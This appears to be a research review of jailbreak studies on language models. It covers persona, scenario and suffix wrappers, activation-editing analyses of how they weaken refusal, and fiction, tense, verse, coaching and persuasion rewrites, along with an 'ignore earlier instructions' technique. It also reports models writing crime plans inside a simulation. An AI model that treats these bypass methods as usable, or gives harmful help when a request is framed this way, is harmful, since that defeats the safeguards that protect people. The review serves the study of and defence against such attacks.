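The suffix alone adds 18.7 points on average across all four models but only 12.5 without Qwen3, so it must have added about 37 points for Qwen3. The scenario alone had no effect on Qwen3 or slightly reduced its harmful compliance. Answer length may explain some of the suffix's larger effect on Qwen3, since Chowdhury and colleagues let it write up to 512 tokens, which leaves more room for harmful detail than the 256 allowed for the other models.

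### Why the interaction changes sign

Without a persona, the scenario and the suffix strongly reinforce each other. With a persona, their joint effect is 9.2 points smaller than the sum of their separate effects. One explanation is that the parts partly substitute for each other. The persona gives the request a context, as the scenario does, so the scenario and the suffix add less when a persona is present.

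The same pattern could arise because success rates cannot exceed 100 percent. The negative interaction averages only 3.6 points on the three smaller models, which implies about 26 points on Qwen3. The complete wrapper drew harmful answers from Qwen3 on 92 percent of requests, so a combination had little room to show its full effect.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that the presence and size of an interaction depend on the scale of measurement. An alternative scale is the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which has no upper limit. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction on this scale as the odds ratio for both factors together divided by the product of their separate odds ratios, so a value of 1 means no interaction.

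For the averages in the table of eight versions, the formula gives about 3.6 without the persona and 0.8 with it. The scenario and response instructions therefore reinforce each other without a persona even when the effect is not measured in percentage points. With a persona, they interfere with each other much less on this scale than in percentage points, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. Both values are rough, because odds ratios calculated from averages over several models can differ from those of the individual models.

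### Which part matters most

A component's measured effect on attack success depends on whether one adds it to the bare request, removes it from the full wrapper or averages its effect over all orders of adding the components. The table shows all three measures for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the only models with published averages for every combination.

| Component | Added to the bare request | Lost when removed from the full wrapper | Shapley value |
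|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 3.7 | 14.4 | 15 |
| Scenario | 5.4 | 29.3 | 24 |
| Suffix | 12.5 | 29.7 | 27 |
| Sum | 21.6 | 73.4 | 66 |

The full wrapper raises harmful compliance by 66.3 points. The effects of adding each component alone to the bare request sum to only a third of that, while the effects of removing each one from the full wrapper sum to more than 66.3 points. Added alone, the suffix raises compliance more than twice as much as the scenario does, but removing either from the full wrapper lowers compliance by about the same amount.

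The persona has the smallest value in every column, but it still adds 31.2 points when only the scenario is present, 24.5 when only the suffix is present, and 14.4 when both are. Adding each component to the bare request on its own would have made the persona seem unimportant.

The removal column is the most relevant to a developer because it estimates how much harmful compliance would fall if the model could learn to disregard one component completely. The model would still give harmful help on at least half of the requests when the other two components were present, so training against a single component would leave most of the problem unsolved.

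### How much depends on the labels

A language model judged the answers and was given the original request but not the wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues did not check a representative sample of its final labels against human judgement. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 factorial labels (about 16 percent) as uncertain, and 8,001 of those were labels of harmful compliance.

Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated each result, giving every uncertain answer and every answer in the "other" category the label least favourable to that result. Adding the scenario to the suffix would still add at least 9.9 points, and adding the suffix to the scenario would add at least 17.9. But the persona's 12.4-point increase could become a 26.5-point reduction, and both interactions could change sign.

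Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, because the judge would have to err in one direction for some combinations and in the other direction for others. The bounds still show that the sampling intervals, which are only a few points wide, understate the uncertainty.

The results for harmless requests give a more concrete reason to doubt the absolute rates. In a later evaluation of Llama, the judge labelled 31.4 percent of answers to these requests as harmful compliance when the requests were placed between the attack exercise's scenario and suffix. The wrapper may have led the model to produce unrequested harmful content, or the judge may have mistaken talk of attacks and defences for harmful help. Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell which. If the judge was mistaken, it probably also inflated the success rates for harmful requests in that wrapper.

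### A larger model and a reasoning model

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried the complete attack-exercise wrapper on Llama-3.1-70B, nearly nine times the size of the smaller Llama. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 2.5 to 34.2 percent, but the model still refused 64.8 percent of requests, compared with 8.5 percent for the smaller Llama in the same wrapper. The two refusal rates come from different judging procedures, but a gap this large suggests that the wrapper transfers only partly, even within one family of models.

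Letting the model reason before it answers made little difference. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 91.1 percent of wrapped AdvBench requests with its thinking mode on and 97.4 percent with it off. For wrapped HarmBench requests, the rate was about 88 percent in both modes. Neither extension tested the components separately, so it is unknown whether they interact the same way in larger or reasoning models.

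### When a persona has a large effect

Adding a persona to a bare request has little effect, which seems to conflict with other experiments and with the popularity of personas in shared templates. Much of the difference comes from which character the persona is. Qin, Lian and colleagues (*Knowing-but-Doing*, 2026) used 80 fictional characters that an earlier benchmark had sorted into four moral levels. They matched each character with five harmful tasks and tested each task alone, with the persona, and with the persona after rewriting the task as a scene. The table gives the changes in attack success in percentage points.

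| Characters | Qwen3-32B: persona added | Qwen3-32B: scene added | DeepSeek-v3.2: persona added | DeepSeek-v3.2: scene added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | −18 | −24 | −32 | +2 |
| Flawed but good | −18 | −13 | −25 | +6 |
| Egoists | +19 | +7 | +24 | +8 |
| Villains | +32 | −4 | +29 | +9 |

Virtuous characters lowered attack success on both models, and selfish or malicious ones raised it. Averaged over all characters, adding a persona raised attack success by about 4 points on Qwen3-32B and lowered it by 1 point on DeepSeek-v3.2. The average effect of personas can therefore be close to zero even when individual personas have large effects.

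*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy (2026)* describes another protective persona. Telling a model it was a safety monitor raised its refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 percent on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The paper illustrates the change with answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

The professional analyst personas that Chowdhury and colleagues tested fall somewhere between paragons and villains, but the two studies also started from different requests. Qin and colleagues took their tasks from a collection that already used persuasion, and the models complied with 58 and 46 percent of them before any persona was added. Their personas were therefore added to requests that already had something like a wrapper, which is the condition in which the analyst personas also had a substantial effect.

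The scene's smaller effects are consistent with the scenario's importance in the factorial experiment. Qin and colleagues never tested a scene without a persona, and their rewriting changed the request's wording as well as its setting. With a villain persona alone, Qwen3-32B complied with 90 percent of tasks, so adding a scene could raise compliance by at most 10 percentage points.

How researchers count success matters at least as much. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a program to find persona descriptions that lowered the refusal rate. On AdvBench, explicit refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99.2 to 0.8 percent, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7 to 4.4 percent. The program selected personas by refusal rate alone, so it did not favor those that produced harmful answers.

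When combined with a persuasion technique, the same persona raised the share of harmful answers from 54.6 to 71.2 percent, which agrees with the factorial result that a persona contributes more alongside other components than alone. Personas transferred unevenly between models. One that the program developed on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals to 1.5 percent on GPT-4o but left them at 87.5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

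*PersonaHate (2026)*, which used personas to generate examples of hate speech for training classifiers, also found large differences between models. Personas lowered the refusal rate from 96.2 to 29.5 percent on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 100 to 79.9 percent on Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 100 to 87.7 percent on Claude-3-Haiku. The paper used a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals. Given Zhang and colleagues' results, fewer such phrases are weak evidence that the answers became more harmful.

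### Measuring what the model registers

A wrapper might work by hiding a request's harm from the model, or the model might still register the harm but with less effect on its answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested these possibilities by comparing activations for harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. They built on earlier findings that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately and that a single direction in the activations can control refusal.

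The models process each token through a stack of blocks, between 28 and 42 in the four models. After each block, a token has a state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. For bare requests, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the states over all tokens of the harmful requests, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a contrast vector $r$, which describes how the model's states differ between harmful and harmless requests. They repeated the calculation with the wrapper in place to get a second contrast, $\delta$, and measured how much of the original contrast survived:

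$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 means that the wrapped contrast is as strong as the bare one in the original direction, and a score near 0 means that it has almost vanished in that direction.

They calculated the score both at the request itself and at the short sequence of markers that opens the assistant's turn, the last thing the model reads before answering. They also separated the requests that the model stopped refusing when the wrapper was added from those it still refused. The table gives the range across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 on AdvBench for the last quarter of the blocks.

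| Place | Wrapper removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The contrast kept most of its strength at the request, whether or not the jailbreak worked. It was weak in both groups at the start of the answer, and weakest when the refusal had disappeared. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, picturing a relay that carries information about harm from the request to the start of the answer.

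Successful wrappers mainly weakened the contrast. In Llama on AdvBench, they shrank it to 29 percent of its original length at the start of the answer, but hardly changed its length at the request. Its direction also changed, but less consistently across models and wrappers.

In these models, a token's state can depend only on earlier text, so a suffix placed after the request cannot change the request's states. This explains part of the difference between the two places. The high score at the request is therefore partly automatic, and it does not prove that information failed to pass from one place to the other.

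Comparing successful and failed jailbreaks at the same place is more informative, but some wrappers left very few refusals to compare. For example, the academic wrapper left only four for Llama on AdvBench. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using one common reference contrast and only the wrappers that left at least 20 refusals. The gap remained, at 0.22 to 0.30 on AdvBench. The comparison was impossible for Qwen3 because it never refused a wrapped request.

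These measurements come from the preliminary comparison, in which the system message changed along with the wrapper for three of the models. Gemma had no system message in either condition and shows the same pattern, so the change of message is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Restoring refusal by editing activations

A weak contrast could accompany compliance without causing it, so Chowdhury and colleagues changed the states at the start of the answer and left the prompt alone. They first added the missing part of the contrast, $r - \delta$, to the states of wrapped harmful requests. With the best settings, Llama then refused 100 percent of the requests that had previously got past it. In the opposite test, they removed or reversed the contrast on bare requests, which eliminated up to 96.8 percent of Qwen2.5's refusals.

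These are the best results from a search over many blocks and edit strengths, measured on the same requests that supplied the contrasts. They show that the states can control refusal, but they probably overstate how well the edits would work on new requests. The edit also failed in some cases. In Qwen3, it restored refusal almost completely in the attack-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 points in the military one.

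In a more careful experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the average change in the states when each component was present, then subtracted a multiple of that change from the states, one component at a time. They fixed the settings in advance and tested them on 258 AdvBench pairs, with the military and attack-exercise wrappers. The table gives the resulting change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

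| Component reversed | Other components present | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Suffix | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Scenario | Persona and suffix | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Suffix | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Suffix | Persona and scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | Scenario and suffix | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

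Reversing either the scenario or the suffix reduced harmful compliance in every model when the prompt had no persona, but most of the same edits did little when it had one. Deleting the scenario text from the full wrapper had lowered harmful compliance by 29.3 points on the three smaller models, so the edits do not always reproduce the effect of removing a component. Adding the suffix text changed behaviour more than adding the scenario text, but the scenario edit had the stronger effect in three of the four models.

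The small effect of reversing the persona may not hold for every persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models (2026)* pushed a Llama model's activations towards a compliant persona, and most refusals disappeared. Removing the persona direction at one late layer restored the refusal rate to 96.8 percent, close to the original 97.4, whereas removing a random direction left it at 1.6 percent. However, this experiment imposed the persona directly through the activations, and a prompt with a few sentences about a security analyst may produce a much weaker representation of the persona.

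### Side effects on harmless requests

The edits that reduced harmful answers also made models refuse more harmless requests. Reversing the scenario without a persona raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The Llama figure is an average of two neighbouring blocks with very different results. Editing at block 12 lowered harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by about 1 point. Editing at block 13 lowered harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 66. The block 13 edit seems to have pushed Llama towards refusing in general.

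The complete military scene, without the persona, also damaged Gemma's answers to harmless requests. Before any edit, only 9.3 percent of these answers were useful, and 81.8 percent were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit at one block, Gemma refused every harmless request, yet 43.4 percent of its answers were useful because many refusals offered a safe alternative.

### Attention heads and a feed-forward module in Llama

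Chowdhury and colleagues used activation patching to locate the effects more precisely. This method overwrites some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which city to name.

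Chowdhury and colleagues did the same with pairs of prompts that differed in one component, using Llama-3.1-8B and the attack-exercise wrapper without its persona. Within a block, they looked at the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward module, which then transforms each token's state separately.

For the scenario, three heads in block 15 had the largest effect. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from the prompt without a scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). For the suffix, replacing the output of the feed-forward module in block 10 lowered harmful compliance by 33.3 points (27.5 to 39.3), and replacing the outputs of three heads in block 12 lowered it by 29.5 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads that contained none of the selected ones did not reproduce these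 reductions.

The reverse replacement had much less effect. Copying the scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without a scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, and copying the suffix heads' outputs into a prompt without a suffix raised it by only 1.2 points. The heads therefore matter to a wrapper that already works, but their outputs cannot replace the missing text.

Patching these sites changed refusals of harmless requests by less than one point, unlike the broader edits. This is encouraging, but only 14.3 percent of answers to harmless requests were useful before any edits, so usefulness had little room to fall.

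What the heads compute is still unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads distinguish between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Moving the heads' outputs between prompts with those two instructions changed harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But moving them between differently worded instructions to analyse lowered compliance by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another, so the heads respond to wording as well as to the proposed distinction.

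Restoring the suffix heads' original outputs left the suffix module's effect unchanged, so this test also failed to support the idea that the module works through those heads.

The sites are specific to one small model and one wrapper. At least 230 of the 258 test requests had already appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced where the researchers looked. Similar results on a separate set of 128 requests make chance an unlikely explanation, but no test on entirely new requests has yet confirmed the size of the effects.

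## Fictional framing compared with eleven other techniques, alone and in pairs

In the factorial experiment, adding a scenario raised attack success only a little for a bare request, but a lot for one that already had response instructions. Fiction looks much stronger in *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with eleven other ways of rewriting a harmful request. Fiction by itself got harmful answers to between 46.6 and 69.9 percent of requests, depending on the model. Few pairs of techniques did better than the stronger of the two alone.

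### Twelve ways to rewrite a request

Bugnot and colleagues used 520 requests from AdvBench to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. For each technique, they instructed a language model to rewrite every request. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier labelled the answer unsafe and another found that it did what the original request asked. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

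| Technique | What the rewrite does | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Places the request in a story | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| False premises | Asserts falsehoods that make the request seem acceptable | 16.3 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Faulty argument | Uses a fallacy to justify answering | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model has special access | 12.9 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
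| Role-play | Gives the model a role | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Examples | Shows the model complying with similar requests | 7.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| Forced completion | Starts a text for the model to finish | 6.7 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| Translation | Puts the request in another language | 6.2 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Encryption | Puts the request in a cipher | 4.0 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the request | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
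| Instruction override | Tells the model to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Obfuscation | Scatters stray characters through the request | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fiction succeeded far more often than any other technique. The average success rate across all twelve techniques is 11.9 percent on DeepSeek, 14.8 on GPT-3.5 and 7.0 on GPT-4, but without fiction it falls to 7.3, 9.8 and 3.4. The table doesn't include requests sent without any technique, but these probably seldom succeeded, since several techniques scored zero or nearly zero.

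Translation and encryption worked best on GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models. Wei and colleagues had expected encodings to become more dangerous as models learned to read them, but these two techniques worked less well on GPT-4.

### Why fiction beat role-play

The type of character may explain why role-play scored low here even though the AIM template had earlier succeeded on GPT-3.5. AIM relied on an amoral character who never refuses. Bugnot and colleagues' example role is a respectable security expert, much like the analyst personas that had little effect on a bare request in the factorial experiment.

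The fictional rewrites also contain more than a setting. In the paper's example, the story includes a skilled character and a worthy cause, followed by a request for the thing the character makes. This combines scenario framing with a persona, a reason to comply and a task instruction. The 46.6 to 69.9 percent therefore measures the combined effect of these components rather than fiction alone, which may be why it is so much larger than the effect of a scenario alone in the factorial experiment.

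A language model wrote the rewrites, so each score also depends on how well that model applied the technique. A story can state the request in full, but a paraphrase can soften it into something harmless, and stray characters can make it unreadable. The success rate counts an answer that doesn't address the original request as a failure, just like a refusal, so the near-zero scores for paraphrase and obfuscation don't show that the tested models recognised and refused those requests.

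The success rates also depend on which models were tested. Bugnot and colleagues picked models that block direct requests but not every weak technique, because they could learn nothing about combinations from a model that blocks everything. Their rates are weak evidence about 2026 models, on which other researchers have since tried combinations.

### Two tests for a pair

Twelve techniques give $12 \times 11 = 132$ ordered pairs. Order matters because the second technique rewrites the output of the first and may undo its changes. Each pair had to pass two tests, which Bugnot and colleagues call completeness and validity.

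Completeness requires that the final prompt still show traces of both techniques. Language-model classifiers checked for these traces and were right about 92 percent of the time on 266 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand. Most pairs that began with obfuscation failed on every request, because the next rewrite lost the stray characters or could not work with them. Encryption followed by paraphrase also tended to lose one of the two techniques. Pairs with false premises survived best, with both techniques still visible in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. The researchers then dropped every pair that survived less often than the median pair, which for DeepSeek meant those that survived in fewer than 134 prompts.

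Validity requires that the pair succeed more often than either technique alone. If $v(i \rightarrow j)$ is the success rate when technique $i$ comes first and $j$ second, counting only prompts in which both survive, the condition is

$$v(i \rightarrow j) > \max\{v(i),\, v(j)\}.$$

This test is easier to pass than one for a positive interaction. On GPT-4, false premises succeeded on 9.8 percent of requests and fiction on 46.6 percent, so a combination of the two passes if it succeeds on more than 46.6 percent. A positive interaction would require more than 56.4 percent, the sum of the two rates, assuming that the bare request almost never succeeds.

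### How few pairs helped

Depending on the model, about 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5 to 14 percent) passed both tests. The filter had already ruled out half of the 132, so roughly 10 to 28 percent of the remaining pairs passed.

Some of these pairs may have passed by chance. With 134 prompts, a success rate near 15 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and the validity test doesn't allow for this error. But if every remaining pair had been exactly as effective as its stronger technique, random variation would have pushed nearly half of them over the threshold. Far fewer passed, so adding a second technique usually made the attack less effective.

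Lost text does not explain all of this. In pairs that combined an instruction override with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrase, both techniques remained intact in an average of 338 prompts, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76 percent of the time. Translation alone succeeded 24.4 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, so adding the override seems to have cancelled most of its effect there. This may be because an order to ignore earlier instructions is a familiar sign of an attack and makes a refusal more likely.

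In the factorial experiment, by contrast, every pair of components did much better than either component alone. That experiment kept the request and the segments around it fixed, so one component could not damage another, whereas the second rewrite in the pairing study altered everything, including the request. The pairing results are therefore better evidence about applying rewrites in sequence than about whether, for example, a story and a false premise would reinforce each other in a carefully written template.

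### Does fiction amplify other techniques?

When fiction came second, after false premises, a faulty argument, privilege escalation or translation, the pair did better than the first technique alone but consistently worse than fiction alone. Putting fiction first generally lowered success further. On GPT-4, false premises alone had a success rate of 9.8 percent and fiction alone 46.6 percent, so a pair of the two that lands between those rates improves on false premises but falls short of fiction. Bugnot and colleagues describe fiction as an amplifier because adding it improved on the first technique, but the simpler explanation is that fiction is strong and the other technique weakens it.

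One of the paper's tables marks false premises followed by fiction as a gain on all three models, but the text states that no pair improved on all three. Both can be right only if the table compares the pair with false premises alone.

Transfer between models was poor. Adding examples after false premises, a faulty argument or translation helped on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. Bugnot and colleagues attribute such differences to each model's safety training. That may be so, but the fact that no pair passed on all three models is weak evidence for any explanation, because with so few successes per model, we would expect fewer than one such pair by chance.

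### Lower stakes or an unfamiliar form

Framing a request as a story could weaken a refusal by making the request look inconsequential, since the events in a story don't really happen. It could also work because safety training included few harmful requests in the form of stories, which would be a case of mismatched generalization. If low stakes matter, other signs that nothing real will follow should also work, even in plain prose, and signs of real consequences should bring refusals back. If unfamiliarity matters, unusual forms should work even without any hint that the stakes are low.

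The single-technique results suggest that unfamiliarity alone does not explain attack success. Ciphers and stray characters make a request look far stranger than a story does, but they hardly ever succeeded on GPT-4. However, they may have failed because the model could not parse the request, so a better comparison would change the request's form while keeping it easy to understand.

### Past and future

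Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested changes of tense in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past and, in a separate test, as questions about the future. They tried each request up to 20 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. The table gives success rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. R2D2 is a research model trained to resist optimised strings, and the o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

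| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

Repeated attempts inflate these figures, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57 percent of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense requests succeeded more often than future-tense ones on every model, by 4 to 49 percentage points. Both versions are short, readable questions, so strangeness alone does not obviously explain the gap.

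Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations that match the two readings of fiction. Models may treat questions about history as more benign than questions about future actions. Or the training data may contain more refusals of future and hypothetical requests, which would leave models less familiar with harmful requests about the past. Summaries of the o1 models' reasoning give some support to the first explanation, since they often described a request as potentially harmful but acceptable to answer because it was historical. The answers were often less specific, though, and some would have been of little use to an attacker.

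Fine-tuning on examples of refusals removed the effect. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2 percent of the mix, attack success fell from 74 to 24 percent. At 5 percent it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22 percent of borderline harmless requests, up from 3 percent. The result is consistent with a gap in the training data, as mismatched generalization predicts. It is also consistent with the other explanation, because a model that had learned to treat history as harmless could unlearn that from the same examples.

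The rewrites changed more than tense. Many of the original requests were commands to produce something, while the rewrites asked how people had done it. Without a present-tense question of the same kind, the effect of tense can't be separated from the effect of asking for information instead of a finished product, so part of the success in both the past and the future columns may come from the question form. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), whose title describes the same asymmetry, used a different control, a condition that mixes past and future in one question, to test whether complicated syntax is enough to overwhelm a model's safeguards.

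### Requests in verse

Rewriting a request as verse changes its form without adding a claim that the stakes are low. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty poems the researchers wrote themselves drew unsafe answers 62 percent of the time. The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 convert 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, which raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 8.1 to 43.1 percent.

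The second result is more useful, because every poem has a prose counterpart. It also suggests that "universal" is too strong. The rate rose by 23 to 62 percentage points on the models of seven companies, but by only 7 points on OpenAI's and 3 on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 2.3 to 0.6 percent. The hand-written poems were more effective against some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 9 of the 20 (45 percent), but to only 9.7 percent of the converted requests. The judges could label an answer unsafe for going along with a harmful request even if it gave no usable detail, so some of these answers may have been of little practical help.

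Bisconti and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they understand metaphor better. GPT-5 and its two smaller versions fit this pattern, with attack success rates of 6.1, 3.7 and 1.5 percent on the converted requests. Google's three Gemini 2.5 models do not, with rates all between 65 and 67 percent. Vulnerability was more closely related to which company trained a model than to the model's size.

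Each poem tells a small story in metaphors before it reaches the instruction, so the poems don't test form alone. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up on one open model, Qwen3-14B, in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*. They removed poetic devices from poems and added them to prose, using 30 pairs of prompts for each test. Changing one device altered the outcome in about 16 percent of cases on average. When they removed the rhyme from 30 successful poems, the model refused five, and when they added rhyme to 30 refused prose requests, seven succeeded.

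In all seven, however, the rhymes had displaced explicit harmful words. Sorokoletova and colleagues therefore put the explicit words into the poems and took them out of the prose. This changed the outcomes, while swapping in fairly neutral terms did not. They conclude that no single device is decisive and that verse works through accumulated irregularities, including the loss of words that trigger refusals. The numbers are small, and the study does not report how often a rewording that left the devices alone would have changed the outcome, so some of the 16 percent could be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

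Vocabulary may also explain part of the effect of tense. The past-tense attack worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that requests in these categories contain more conspicuous words. But changing the vocabulary cannot be enough, because paraphrase reached only 0.2 to 2.9 percent in the pairing study.

The researchers who tested verse later tested folktales. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes the tales as keeping the poems' change of style and adding fiction and a breakdown of the task into steps. According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, the tales succeeded only slightly more often than the poems. This suggests that fiction modestly increases success once a request is in a literary style, though the poems were already partly fictional.

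### An ordinary purpose

Framing can also change refusals without any literary style. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models for fallacious arguments, framing each request in seven ways. The Claude and GPT models refused far less often when the request was framed as coaching. When asked for personal attacks on a fictional opponent, they refused almost every direct request but almost none framed as coaching. Political and manipulative framings triggered refusals in two of the four models. The claim under discussion mattered much less, with average refusal rates between 19.3 and 30.3 percent across 80 claims.

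The effect of a coaching request more plausibly comes from its implied purpose than from unfamiliar form, because the request is ordinary and easy to read. However, these requests are mild, and a model may be right to help a student recognise a bad argument. The same frame could have much less effect on requests involving serious harms. Together, the coaching and verse results make it likely that both apparent purpose and unfamiliar form can weaken refusals. A story usually changes both, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

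### When the simulation turns out to be real

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 4.5 to 73.2 percent after the model was told that its fictional plans had real consequences. This appears to support the idea that fictional framing works because the stakes are low, but the request the model refused was not a request to plan a crime.

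VirtualCrime is a text simulation in which a model leads a criminal team through 40 tasks while other models decide what happens. The researchers told all eight tested models in the prompts that they were taking part in a security simulation, and all eight produced detailed plans. After a run, the researchers showed the model a log of its actions and asked three multiple-choice questions: which of the listed actions it had produced, whether it or the user had chosen them, and whether a claim that somebody had carried out the plans was credible. Some versions of the prompt stated that a user had carried out the plans. Others added that investigators had evidence, or that responsibility depended on who had worked out the details.

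Sonnet 4.5 was therefore declining to answer questions about its past conduct. It may have declined because the stakes now seemed real, but the prompt also resembles an attempt to extract a confession, which a model might refuse whether or not it treated the claim as true. Tang and colleagues also count an answer in an invalid format as a refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid answers once the prompt included the claim of real consequences, so they left out its remaining conditions. The six models from other companies never refused, with or without the claim.

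## Authority claims and six other forms of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini lists authority among seven principles for persuading people, along with commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. He helped test all seven on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 126,000 conversations and found that persuasion raised compliance with requests to help make regulated drugs from 35.3 to 51.3 percent.

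### Forty techniques on older models

Persuasion was already a known jailbreak method. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with each of them. They tried 33,600 rewrites of 42 requests on GPT-3.5. They counted an answer as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the highest of five harm scores.

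Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60 percent for some kinds of request, while threats were generally less effective. Success also varied with the subject of the request. Logical appeals worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, whereas negative emotional appeals worked better on campaigning than on legal advice.

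The paper's best-known figure comes from a second experiment with 50 AdvBench requests. Zeng and colleagues tried up to ten rounds of the 40 techniques on each request, stopping at the first success. They succeeded on 92 to 94 percent of requests to Llama-2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because this allowed up to 400 prompts per request, the figure is weak evidence about any one technique. No request succeeded against Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three rounds.

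Zeng and colleagues compared the persuasive rewrites with plain requests, which GPT-3.5 blocked. Rewriting clearly helped, but it also changes a request's length and vocabulary, and sometimes what it asks for. One published example of an emotional appeal asks only for a high-level description, which a model might be more likely to give even without the emotional appeal. Isolating the effect of persuasion requires a control request that matches the rewrite in length, vocabulary and what it asks for.

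### Pairs of prompts

For each principle, Meincke and colleagues wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. In the published example for authority, both prompts describe the same scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, and differ only in which of them asks the question. The famous name appears in both prompts, so its presence alone cannot explain a difference in the answers.

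The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reasoned before answering, and all three are small models within their companies' ranges. The researchers chose six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category, and ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version 500 times:

$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000.$$

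A language model graded each answer as no compliance (a refusal), partial compliance (naming ingredients but holding back key details such as quantities or temperatures) or full compliance (including such specifics). Dolan (2026) explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the headline rates count compliance "in some capacity", so they include partial answers. The 16-point rise is therefore in answers that give some help, many of which may fall short of a usable recipe.

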